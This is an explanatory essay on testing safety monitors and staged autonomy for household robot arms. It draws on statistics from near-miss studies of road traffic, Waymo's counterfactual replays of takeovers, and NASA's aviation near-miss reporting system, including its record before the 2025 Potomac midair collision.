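With UniIntervene++, people or automatic helpers controlled the arm for 56% of training steps, and nearly all of that help was automatic. The robot needed less help with practice. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%. When the researchers replaced the agent's choices with random ones in fixed proportions, success fell to 75% on the ring task and from 85% to 80% on towel folding. They did not test how much the unassisted periods contributed.

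The 0.8% figure includes only the time a person spent steering, not the time spent standing by. Training on the ring task took 131 minutes, with a person in control for about 24 seconds. Someone still had to be ready to take over if the arm did something unsafe, and people are bad at that kind of job.

The agent's reward has no term for danger, so, like its predecessor, the agent can fail to detect a danger that arises while the task is going well. UniIntervene++ automates most of the coaching but leaves safety to the person. A kitchen arm would need a separate safety monitor, which the manufacturer would have to test before anyone stopped watching the arm.

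### Testing the monitor alongside a person

The first test runs the monitor on dangerous and harmless recordings held out of its training data. Engineers should hold out whole days or households, because if images of the same knife swing appear in both the training data and the test, the monitor only has to recognise a scene it has already seen. The test should also include new tasks, on which Shan and colleagues' detector did much worse.

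Next, the monitor runs in parallel with a parent who approves or rejects each proposed motion. The software records the monitor's verdicts without showing them, because a parent who sees the alarms may start to rely on them. Reviewers then check which flagged motions were really dangerous. Suppose they confirm 70:

| | Monitor flagged it | Monitor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent rejected it** | 40 | 10 |
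| **Parent let it pass** | 20 | Unknown |

The parent caught 50 dangerous motions and the monitor caught 60, including 40 that both caught. The monitor therefore caught 80% of the parent's motions, and the parent caught 67% of the monitor's. If their misses are independent, there were about 50 × 60 / 40 = 75 dangerous motions in total. Together they caught 70, so neither caught about five of them.

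That estimate is probably too low. The parent and the monitor could easily both miss a knife left with its handle over the edge of the counter, especially if the monitor learned from the same parent's decisions. In the breast-screening study, two experts independently examined every woman's mammograms and screening found 8,761 cancers, but another 2,046 were found through symptoms within three years. Some of these had probably developed since the screening, but others may have been present then and missed by both experts. Reviewers of the arm should therefore also check a random sample of motions that neither the parent nor the monitor flagged.

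The ten motions that only the parent caught are the most useful for improving the monitor. But once engineers have trained the monitor on those motions, they need new cases for the next test.

Planting fake dangers to keep the parent alert is a weaker alternative. Airport security does this with simulated threats, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) reports that people found no more with planted targets than when two people screened independently.

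### How many dangerous cases are enough

Suppose the monitor catches all 300 dangerous cases in a test. If its true miss rate is $p$, the chance of catching $n$ independent cases in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

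Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 cases and no misses, the miss rate could still be about 1%.

| Dangerous cases, all caught | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Whether a 1% miss rate is acceptable depends on how often danger arises and how many arms are in use. If one in 100,000 proposed motions is dangerous and an arm proposes 500 a day, the monitor lets a dangerous one through about every 55 years in a single home, or about 18 times a year across 1,000 homes.

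The cases have to be dangerous because a monitor can miss a danger only when there is one. Suppose the arm runs for 300 days without an incident and makes 150,000 motions, of which perhaps one or two are dangerous. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a 22% chance of encountering no dangerous proposals in that time, and most dangerous motions don't injure anyone. Running without incidents helps measure false alarms, but it provides almost no evidence about misses.

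If one proposal in 100,000 is dangerous, a single home would take 164 years to produce 300 dangerous ones, and a thousand homes would take 60 days. The manufacturer can also stage them with a blunt knife and a dummy hand, as long as the cases vary. Repeating one knife swing 300 times would show very little about glasses, jugs or a child who approaches from behind.

Repeating the test until the monitor passes also makes the pass unreliable, so engineers have to count the failed tests too. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 cases in one test, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten tests with new cases each time.

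An imperfect monitor can still be better than the parent. If a parent misses 30% of rare dangers, a monitor that misses 5% is a large improvement. But the monitor's mistakes may be more systematic. If it can't recognise a ceramic knife, it will miss that danger in every home with the same software, whereas a tired parent's lapse affects only one home.

### Widening the arm's freedom in stages

The manufacturer can hand over the easier jobs first:

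| Stage | What the arm does without a person watching | What the parents do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Approve every motion while the monitor runs silently |
| 2 | Puts away plates and spoons in an empty kitchen | Approve all other motions and review recordings |
| 3 | Puts away plates and spoons with people in the room | Approve motions with knives and glasses, and review recordings |
| 4 | Puts away knives and glasses in an empty kitchen | Answer calls and review recordings |

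Each stage needs its own dangerous cases, because a perfect record with plates is no evidence of safety with knives. A stage for handling knives near the child may never be justified, since the arm can wait until the child has left.

The manufacturer could use the rule that UniIntervene++ applies to unassisted periods, where the robot gets more freedom after repeated successes and loses some after a safety failure. A single confirmed miss should return the arm to the previous stage. From stage 2 onwards, the monitor must be able to stop the arm without waiting for a parent to respond.

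Some changes call for a return to stage 1, even if nothing has gone wrong:

- **The policy changes.** The monitor's test results came from the old policy's mistakes. A policy that learns every day would never leave stage 1, so the manufacturer should keep it fixed between updates and test each update.
- **The home changes.** The family may move house or renovate the kitchen, or a baby may start to crawl and turn up at floor level, where the monitor has only ever seen the cat.
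- **The task changes.** A monitor tested on unloading the dishwasher may not recognise the dangers of a hot pan.

The second time through can be quicker because engineers can replay the recorded dangerous cases through the monitor in a few minutes. They still need new parallel running to see the mistakes the changed arm makes. By then the parents may not have watched the arm closely for a year, so they should have to decide whether to approve each motion instead of standing by with a stop button.

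## Testing whether near-misses predict real harm

A monitor can catch every motion that reviewers mark as dangerous and still prevent few injuries, because most of those motions would not have hurt anyone. A policy can likewise need fewer blocks every month without causing fewer injuries. To find out whether the family is safer, engineers have to know how the recorded events relate to injuries. Road safety researchers have studied this question for decades, because crashes are rare and near-crashes are common, and they have far more data than is available for household robots.

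### Fewer events do not have to mean fewer injuries

The rate of harm $H$ depends on how often each type of dangerous event happens and how often it ends badly:

$$H = \sum_i r_i\, p_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the rate of events of type $i$ and $p_i$ is the chance that such an event causes harm. The equation holds by definition, as long as every injury belongs to exactly one type and the list includes types that nobody records. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses the same structure for cars. It multiplies how often a scenario occurs by the probability of a crash and by the severity of the consequences, then adds up the results for all scenarios.

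Suppose kitchen arms cause 4 injuries per million hours. One happens when a knife passes close to a hand, which the parents often see and stop. The other three happen when the child pulls down something the arm left at the edge of the counter, and no sensor or parent records anything beforehand. Engineers then remove 90% of the close passes:

| Per million hours | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded close passes | 1,000 | 100 |
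| Injuries from close passes | 1 | 0.1 |
| Injuries from objects left at the edge | 3 | 3 |
| All injuries | 4 | 3.1 |

Recorded events fall by 90% and injuries by 22.5%. Even if the engineers removed every close pass, three quarters of the injuries would remain.

This example assumes that the chance of injury per close pass stays at 1 in 1,000, but it may change. If the 900 passes that disappeared were all mild and would never have touched anybody, the remaining 100 account for all the risk, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an injury. Logged close passes would still fall by the same 90%, but the family would still face 4 injuries per million hours.

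### The accident triangle

Many safety programmes assume a fixed ratio between minor events and serious ones. The idea goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents in the first half of the twentieth century. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, illustrate it as a triangle with 300 unsafe acts at the base, 29 minor injuries in the middle and one major injury at the top. If the ratio is fixed, cutting unsafe acts by 90% also cuts major injuries by 90%. In the equation, a fixed ratio means that there is only one type of event and its $p$ never changes.

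Guo and colleagues point out that this requires all three levels to have the same causes. In their example, a machine in a workplace injures hands, and objects falling from the roof kill people. Hand injuries are more frequent, but a better guard on the machine would not prevent the deaths. Some precursors come before a serious accident of the same kind, as they did before the 2025 midair collision near Washington, but somebody has to establish this for each kind of accident.

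According to Dozza (2020), in *What is the relation between crashes from crash databases and near crashes from naturalistic data?*, most researchers accept some version of Heinrich's law for traffic, although nobody has proved it. Minor crashes often go unreported, and near-crashes have no objective definition. The assumption has still influenced policy. Dozza traces a 2009 presidential ban on phone use by US federal employees to a study that counted crashes and near-crashes together and found a 23-fold risk from texting.

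The ratios that researchers have measured differ enormously:

| Data | Near-misses per crash |
|---|---|
| Conflicts in traffic simulations, compared with real crashes | About 20,000 |
| 100 cars followed for a year, all events | 11 |
| The same cars, conflicts with a vehicle ahead | 25 |
| The same cars, conflicts involving no other vehicle | 2 |
| The same cars, conflicts with an object in the road | 0.7 |
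| A later study of 5.5 million trips | 1.7 |

The first five rows come from Guo and colleagues and the last from *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, which lists 2,705 near-crashes and 1,549 crashes. Part of the spread in the ratio reflects different definitions, but the ratio also varies among conflict types within the 100-car study, which used the same definitions for all of them.

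### What happened in the 100 cars

The 100-car study recorded commuters around Washington, D.C., with cameras, radar and motion sensors. Software flagged more than 110,000 moments for signs such as hard braking, and reviewers who watched the videos kept 10,548 events. A near-crash was an event in which somebody avoided a crash only by braking, steering or accelerating close to the vehicle's limits. A crash was any contact that transferred measurable energy, so most crashes were minor. Of the 69 crashes, only 5 led to an injury or set off an airbag, while 36 were light contacts or tyre strikes that nobody reported to the police.

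Guo and colleagues used these data to test whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes. Some results favour the idea. They found no contributing factor that appeared only in crashes, and the average number of factors was almost the same, at 2.04 for crashes and 2.14 for near-crashes. Drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes. For a driver with $x$ near-crashes, the fitted number of crashes was

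$$\lambda = e^{-2.31 + 0.21x},$$

so each further near-crash went with 1.23 times as many crashes. The formula gives 0.10 crashes for a driver with no near-crashes, 0.28 for one with five and 0.81 for one with ten. It has no term for distance driven, though, and people who drive more have more opportunities for both.

The numbers of crashes and near-crashes also rose and fell together across road conditions, with a nearly perfect correlation for road surface ($R^2 = 0.99$). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most driving takes place on dry roads, which therefore have the most events of every kind. The ratio also varied widely. There were 13 near-crashes per crash on dry roads but only one per crash on snow, where there were just four of each.

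The two kinds of event differed most clearly in whether the driver reacted. Drivers reacted in 95% of the 760 near-crashes with usable data and in 66% of the 68 crashes. When the danger was a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. Guo and colleagues do not count this as a difference in causes, because the reaction comes at the end of the sequence, after drowsiness or an icy road has created the danger. That is reasonable for a study of risk factors, but for a kitchen arm, the chance that somebody reacts in time is a large part of $p$, so engineers can't leave it out.

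The reaction may also help to explain a bias in the next result. Guo and colleagues estimated how strongly five factors were associated with crashes, then repeated the calculation with the near-crashes added. They used the odds ratio, which is above 1 if a factor is more common before events than in ordinary driving. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

| Factor | Crashes only | Crashes and near-crashes |
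|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.12 (3.94 to 12.87) | 4.32 (3.48 to 5.36) |
| Complex distraction, such as dialling a phone | 5.58 (2.23 to 13.98) | 4.29 (3.11 to 5.91) |
| Road not dry | 3.11 (1.81 to 5.33) | 1.56 (1.28 to 1.90) |
| Bad weather | 1.79 (0.89 to 3.63) | 1.12 (0.87 to 1.44) |
| No daylight | 1.40 (0.86 to 2.28) | 1.21 (1.04 to 1.40) |

The near-crashes made every estimate more precise and every estimate lower. To see why, let $A$ be the number of crashes with the factor and $B$ the number without it, and let $C$ and $D$ be the same counts for ordinary driving. The odds ratio is $AD/BC$. If there are $\lambda$ near-crashes for every crash, with or without the factor, adding them changes nothing except the sample size:

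$$\frac{A(1+\lambda)\,D}{B(1+\lambda)\,C} = \frac{AD}{BC}.$$

But drowsy drivers had about 7 near-crashes per crash, and other drivers had 12. Drowsy drivers are less likely to avoid a crash once they are in danger, so drowsiness is less common among near-crashes than among crashes, and the pooled figure understates its risk.

Guo and colleagues suggest treating such estimates as lower bounds. This worked for all five factors, but it isn't a general rule, because some situations produce many near-misses and no harm. For example, following a slower vehicle that kept a constant speed led to 155 near-crashes and no crashes. A safety critic trained on those events would learn to rate this situation as dangerous, even though drivers almost always avoid crashing in it.

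Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, analyzed part of the same data and reached a more negative conclusion. Using two different methods, they found a severe discrepancy between crashes in which the participant's car hit the vehicle ahead and near-crashes in which it almost did. They also concluded that these crashes had little relevance for improving road safety. A possible reason is that, by Guo and colleagues' figures, 11 of the 15 crashes with a vehicle ahead were too minor for anyone to call the police. The serious crashes that matter most may not resemble either these minor crashes or the near-crashes.

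### Larger and more recent studies

Newer studies have more data, but the relationship they find still depends on the setting. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on about 166,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. The braking data came from cars connected to Google's Android Auto. One freeway merge in California had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and drivers there braked hard over 70 times as often as on the average freeway in the state.

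Stretches of road with more hard braking had higher crash rates in both states, after adjustment for road type, number of lanes and the presence of ramps. The link was about ten times stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the rate of hard braking is associated with 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1% more in California. A robot manufacturer that estimated the relationship between near-misses and harm in one group of homes could be similarly wrong if it applied that estimate to another group.

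The braking data covered a recent month, while the crashes came from the previous ten years. Li and colleagues note that this limits their result to lasting features, such as the layout of a junction. The result does not establish that crashes increase after hard braking does.

Dozza tested whether cyclists' near-crashes in Gothenburg happened at places and times where the risk of a crash was high, allowing for the number of cyclists on the road. The average risk score was 1.30 for near-crashes and 1.18 for randomly chosen moments of cycling. With only 30 near-crashes and 77 random moments, the difference was not statistically significant.

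One way to improve the match is to rate how serious each near-miss was. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity in Naturalistic Driving Data* (McClafferty and Walker, 2024) describes a rating by trained observers. For *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (Virginia Tech, July 2026), people rated 2,000 near-crashes by severity. The study compared these with crashes of four severity levels and with ordinary driving, and concluded that near-crashes are useful for modelling events of high and moderate severity but that their validity for extreme crashes still needs work. This gap matters for a kitchen arm because extreme outcomes are the ones parents most want it to avoid.

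### Near-misses are the dangers that people escaped

An event counts as a near-miss only if nobody got hurt. The near-miss log therefore contains mostly dangers that are easy to escape, and the hard ones are more likely to turn up in the injury reports. Here is an invented year of data from a fleet of kitchen arms:

| The child approaches | Dangerous moments | Near-misses | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
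| From the front, in view of the camera | 1,000 | 998 | 2 |
| From behind | 20 | 14 | 6 |

Almost 99% of the near-misses involve a child in front of the arm, but six of the eight injuries involve a child behind it. Engineers who start with the most common near-miss would be working on a hazard where they could prevent at most two of the injuries.

Interventions have a similar bias, because a parent can block a motion only after noticing the danger. A log of blocks therefore overrepresents dangers that are easy to see. If a child behind the arm is hard for both the camera and the parent to see, neither log will contain many such cases, and a blocker trained on them will be weakest where people most need it.

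Statisticians call this distortion selection bias. *Magnitude of selection bias in road safety epidemiology, a primer* (2018) describes the reverse case, in which drivers usually enter the data because they had an accident. When the outcome affects who is included, a risk factor can appear harmless or even protective. The primer compares this with the "obesity paradox", in which obesity seems to lower the risk of death among people with a chronic disease.

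Engineers can correct part of the bias by weighting events differently. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) adds near-crashes to a set of real crashes because a near-crash easily becomes a crash if the driver behind reacts later or brakes less hard. It includes only near-crashes that resemble one of the crashes, and weights them so that the overall mix still matches the crashes. In the kitchen example, each near-miss from behind would count about 214 times as much as one from the front. Those weights depend on only eight injuries. Weighting also can't correct for a type of injury that has no recorded near-misses.

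### Extrapolating from near to nearer

Another approach extrapolates from near-misses instead of counting injuries. If the arm often comes within a second of touching someone, occasionally within half a second and rarely within a fifth of a second, that pattern may indicate how often it will make contact. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate how often rare floods occur, provides a mathematical form for the extrapolation.

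Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, explain a common version. The measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would touch if both kept moving as they are. For each encounter, the software records the lowest value and keeps it only if it is below a threshold $w$. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which encounters go below a strict enough threshold follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that an encounter goes at least $y$ seconds below it is then

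$$P(y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Fitting the curve to the recorded encounters gives the scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$. Contact means a time to collision of zero, so the probability of contact is $P(w)$.

For the kitchen arm, with a threshold of 1 second, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\xi = -0.2$, the formula predicts that 7.8% of encounters under 1 second get below half a second and 0.6% get below a fifth of a second. Engineers can check both figures against the log. The formula also predicts that 0.032% end in contact, or 1.6 contacts per 5,000 such encounters across a fleet. The log may never have recorded a contact.

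The answer is very sensitive to the shape of the curve:

| Shape $\xi$ | Chance of contact per encounter | Expected contacts in 5,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.60% | 30 |
| −0.15 | 0.22% | 11 |
| −0.20 | 0.032% | 1.6 |
| −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

With a shape parameter $\xi$ of −0.25, the curve ends exactly at zero seconds, which gives contact a probability of zero. Estimates of $\xi$ from a few hundred encounters can easily be off by 0.05, so engineers should report the whole range of estimates.

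The method has worked in a few tests against real or simulated crashes. Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues (2018), in *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, used a related version on 100 volunteers overtaking in a driving simulator. In 463 manoeuvres, the driver finished less than 1.5 seconds from a head-on collision, and another 9 ended in a collision. From the near-collisions alone, the researchers estimated the chance of a collision at 0.0195. The actual rate was 9 of these 472 manoeuvres, or 0.0191. The agreement may be partly luck, because with so few collisions the true chance could be anywhere from about 0.007 to 0.031.

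Liu and colleagues used simulated near-misses to predict crash rates at five junctions in Leeds, then compared the predictions with police records. They simulated five hours of traffic at each junction, using a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of recorded driving. The predicted crash rate was within the 95% confidence interval of the real one at all five junctions when they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, but at only three when they pooled the hours. The intervals are wide, though, such as 0.21 to 2.92 for a junction with one crash a year. Predictions based on near-misses from a conventional simulator, in which cars follow fixed rules, were zero or invalid at every junction.

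Other studies have no crashes to check their predictions against. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied an extreme value model to sensor data from Waymo's self-driving cars, and could test it only on near-misses that were not used to fit it. The model predicted too many of the most severe near-misses and too few of the milder ones. Its error could be larger for crashes. According to the review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), Anis and colleagues extended this approach in 2026 to estimate crash risk along whole road corridors, and added near-misses between vehicles and road infrastructure.

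Extrapolation makes several assumptions that a kitchen arm could break:

- **Nothing changes on the way to zero.** Cavadas and colleagues describe this as a smooth process. If the arm's automatic stop cuts in at 0.3 seconds, encounters above and below that point follow different patterns. The curve from the upper part then describes an arm without a stop.
- **The encounters are independent and come from the same process.** A policy update or a new baby changes the process, so engineers have to start the fit again.
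- **The measure reaches zero when harm occurs.** Contact with a spoon at zero seconds is harmless. A knife left with its handle over the edge of the counter has no time to collision until the child pulls it down.

### Replaying what the person prevented

When a person intervenes, engineers can't observe what would have happened otherwise. They can estimate it with counterfactual simulation, which simulates the robot's original action from the moment the person stepped in.

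Waymo described an early large-scale use of this method in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). Trained operators sat in most of its cars and could take over at any time. After each takeover, the analysis went through these steps:

1. A simulator started with the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the takeover, and ran the driving software onwards for a few seconds.
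2. The analysts checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else.
3. If it did, they replaced the other person's recorded path with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision. Without this step, the replay can invent crashes. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian, but the operator took over and kept going. The driver behind had no reason to brake in reality, but would have braked if the car had slowed.
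4. If the simulation still ended in contact, they estimated its severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the replay produced no contact, so treating every takeover as an averted crash would exaggerate the danger at least a thousandfold. But over 6.1 million miles with operators and 65,000 without, the cars had 18 actual contacts, and the replays added another 29. Operators had prevented five of the eight most severe events. A record of actual collisions alone would have missed most of the collisions the software was likely to have without operators.

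Schwall and colleagues ran the software version that was in the car at the time, because newer versions had already benefited from these takeovers and their results would have been misleadingly good. Replaying blocks that a kitchen arm's policy has already trained on would inflate its results in the same way.

Schwall and colleagues call the replays informative but not definitive. Their models gave one fixed response for each situation, although a slightly slower reaction can turn a miss into a contact. Varying the response gives a probability instead. Suppose the father blocked 40 knife motions in a month, and engineers replay each one 1,000 times with different hand movements and reaction times:

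| Blocked motions | Replays that end in contact | Expected contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | 0 |
| 9 | 1% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.40 |

All 40 blocks look alike in the log, but one accounts for about 80% of the risk. Engineers could use these probabilities as $p$ in the equation for the harm rate, or as labels for a safety critic. They could also repeat the riskiest motions on a real arm with a dummy hand to see whether the contact would cut the hand or only nudge it.

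The simulated people remain the weak point. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) notes that motion models trained mainly on normal driving rarely produce meaningful accidents. Liu and colleagues' simulator produced near-misses realistic enough to predict crash rates, but the crashes it produced directly were unrealistic. It had none at three junctions, and at a fourth its crashes corresponded to 47,304 a year, where the police had recorded fewer than three. A model of a child trained on uneventful evenings in the kitchen may be just as unreliable in the last half second before contact.

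Replay also has the same bias as the log if engineers replay only the motions that people blocked. They should add a random sample of uneventful motions and vary the child's position and timing in those too. Some motions that nobody stopped will turn out to have been near-misses.

### Tests for a robot developer

Guo and colleagues propose two requirements for using near-crashes as a stand-in for crashes: the two should have the same or similar causes, and they should be strongly associated across different settings. A robot developer can test both requirements, as well as whether precursors predict later injuries.

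One test is whether precursors and injuries have the same causes. For every injury and a sample of precursors, reviewers note what the arm was holding, where the person came from, what the camera could see and whether anyone reacted. They then look for factors that appear only in the injuries. They also check whether the log already contained a precursor of the same kind before each injury. If only one injury in four had such a precursor, as in the example at the start, removing precursors can prevent at most about a quarter of injuries. Reviewers should also compare factors within each type of event. In the 100-car study, crashes and near-crashes had a similar average number of factors overall, but for conflicts with a vehicle ahead the average was 2.93 in crashes and 2.27 in near-crashes.

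Developers check whether the ratio of injuries to near-misses is stable by calculating it separately for knives and glasses, wet and dry dishes, busy and quiet kitchens, and each version of the policy. In the 100-car study, conflicts with a vehicle ahead led to 8 crashes and 334 near-crashes on dry roads, but 7 crashes and 46 near-crashes on other surfaces. The ratio of crashes to near-crashes was about six times as high when the road was not dry.

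Guo and colleagues use invented numbers to show what happens if researchers ignore differences in the ratio of near-crashes to crashes. In 15 crashes, distraction has an odds ratio of 4. Adding 45 near-crashes in a constant ratio leaves the odds ratio at 4 and narrows the confidence interval. If there are instead 1.5 near-crashes per distracted crash and 6 per undistracted crash, adding 45 near-crashes lowers the odds ratio to 1.43, and distraction no longer appears to be a significant risk. When the ratio varies, developers should keep the types of near-miss separate and give each its own $p$. A test that finds no difference is weak evidence of a constant ratio if it includes only a few injuries.

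To test whether near-misses predict injuries, a manufacturer has to measure the near-misses first. It could rank homes by their near-miss rate over six months, adjusted for how much the arm was used near people, and then count injuries over the following year. Suppose 10,000 arms each run for two hours a day and cause 4 injuries per million hours, or about 29 injuries a year. If the half of homes with more near-misses had twice the injury rate of the other half, the injuries would split roughly 19 to 10. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time, so one year of injury data would not be enough to show that near-misses predict injuries, though four years probably would be.

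Even if near-misses predict injuries well, reducing near-misses might not reduce injuries, since a crowded kitchen may cause both. To test this, the manufacturer could randomly choose half of the homes to receive an update that reduces near-misses. If the update cut injuries by 22.5%, as in the first example, a trial in this fleet would need about 19 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then, the homes without the update would have had about 275 injuries.

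No manufacturer should run that trial to the end. A practical substitute is to measure a milder outcome, such as unintended contact with a person. If contacts are 100 times as common as injuries, the same comparison takes about ten weeks. This can show that the update reduces contacts, but the manufacturer still has to investigate every injury to find out whether such a contact came before it.

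## Running a near-miss reporting programme as aviation does

A manufacturer with 10,000 kitchen arms would need years of its own injury records to find out whether near-misses predict injuries. Manufacturers that pooled their near-miss reports would find out sooner, and a fault that one company discovered could be fixed in every company's robots. US aviation has pooled reports this way since 1976, but it failed to act on the many warnings it had before a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025.

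### How NASA's reporting system works

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains.

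The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It concluded that people would report more if somebody other than the regulator received the reports, so it asked NASA to do so. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with four principles:

- Reporting is voluntary. Anyone can send a report, though most come from people who work in aviation.
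- It is confidential. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and the FAA has promised not to ask for them.
- It is non-punitive, within limits. The FAA waives some penalties for people who report their own mistakes.
- It is independent. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA neither writes aviation rules nor punishes people who break them. NASA also bars its analysts from holding jobs with the FAA or an airline.

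The protection from penalties is narrower than it may sound. If a pilot reports flying too high and the FAA learns of the mistake from radar, it can still record a violation. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it then imposes no fine or licence suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
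- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the event, or of when they should have noticed it.

NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached, so a pilot can't use a report to avoid the consequences of a crash but still has a good reason to report a near-miss quickly.

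NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report:

1. Two analysts read it within five working days.
2. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation that could fix it.
3. They combine reports about the same event and choose some for detailed analysis. They may phone the reporter to fill in gaps.
4. They return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of the report, and keep no copy.
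5. They add the analysed report to a public database and destroy the original.

After one alert in 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X on pavement that pilots might mistake for a taxiway in bad weather. The airport did this by choice, because NASA cannot order a fix.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026) lists 9,881 reports and 52 alerts for April 2026, or about one alert for every 190 reports. The total number of reports since 1976 has passed 2.3 million.

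These counts do not measure how safe flying is. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, almost certainly because the pandemic grounded so many flights. ACSF (2026), a safety foundation for charter and business aviation, similarly concludes that reports from a related programme are good for finding where risk is concentrated, but not yet for measuring how much it has changed.

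### What the data showed before the Washington collision

On the evening of January 29, 2025, a PSA Airlines jet flying for American Airlines was approaching Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington. The tower controller asked the crew to switch to runway 33, which meant crossing a helicopter route along the Potomac River. An Army Black Hawk was flying down that route. Its crew twice told the controller that they had the jet in sight, and the controller made them responsible for staying clear of it. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people on board.

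The helicopter was above the route's 200-foot limit, but according to Homendy, even one flying at the limit over the eastern shore would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet landing on runway 33.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) combines warnings that several organisations had collected separately. The commands in the table come from the airliners' collision-avoidance system, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close.

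| What the source counted near the airport | Period | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to ASRS of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | 0.9 a year |
| Pilots' reports of such close calls to airline programmes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | 18 a year |
| Near-miss reports in the Army's own system | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Collision-avoidance commands, whatever aircraft caused them | April 2023 to March 2025 | 366 | 15 a month |
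| Commands caused by helicopters, from airliners' recorders | 2021 to 2024 | 78 | 1.6 a month |
| Airliner and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | 390 a month |
| The closest of these, within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 | 2.2 a month |

The number 85 appears twice by coincidence. One is the number of reports that pilots chose to write, and the other is the number of encounters on radar over a different period. Nobody has shown that they describe the same events.

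ASRS received very few of the warnings. One, from April 2024, described an encounter similar to the collision nine months later. A crew descending along the river got an alert about a helicopter roughly 300 feet below them that the tower had never mentioned. They suggested better separation between landing airplanes and helicopters flying along the river.

The 15 commands a month were for all kinds of intruding aircraft, and helicopters caused only about one every three weeks. The airport had 13.9 commands per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, but this does not show that the airport was safer than average. The system gives no commands to a descending airplane below 900 feet, because it would raise too many false alarms there, so it could not have recorded near-misses at the height where the collision happened.

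An analyst who saw only the total of 390 encounters a month could also have reasonably but wrongly concluded that helicopters and airliners shared the airspace without trouble. The encounters amounted to 1.6% of commercial flights at the airport. The radar data do not show whether the pilots had each other in sight and permission to pass, but most of the encounters were probably routine.

Other evidence showed the danger more directly. In over half of the cases where a helicopter triggered a command, the helicopter may have been above its altitude limit. On the stretch of the route where the collision happened, 260 of 523 helicopter flights in the 13 months before the accident exceeded the limit at least once. The tower's controllers had been asking for years for the route to be moved.

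### Why nobody acted

An FAA system called ARIA scans radar data for risky encounters and sends them to reviewers. It produced 874 alerts for the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision. Homendy explains that the reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. They did not normally look up what pilots had reported, and they had different ideas of what a possible collision looked like.

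A check for broken rules can easily miss a danger that the rules allow. If the people reviewing the kitchen arm's alerts check only whether it stayed below its speed limit, they may approve every knife motion that passes close to a child at a permitted speed.

The tower controllers had recognised the problem without any statistics. In 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. A working group of controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the route, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that they were given no explanation when managers higher up did not adopt it. The group also wanted to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term only for places on the ground.

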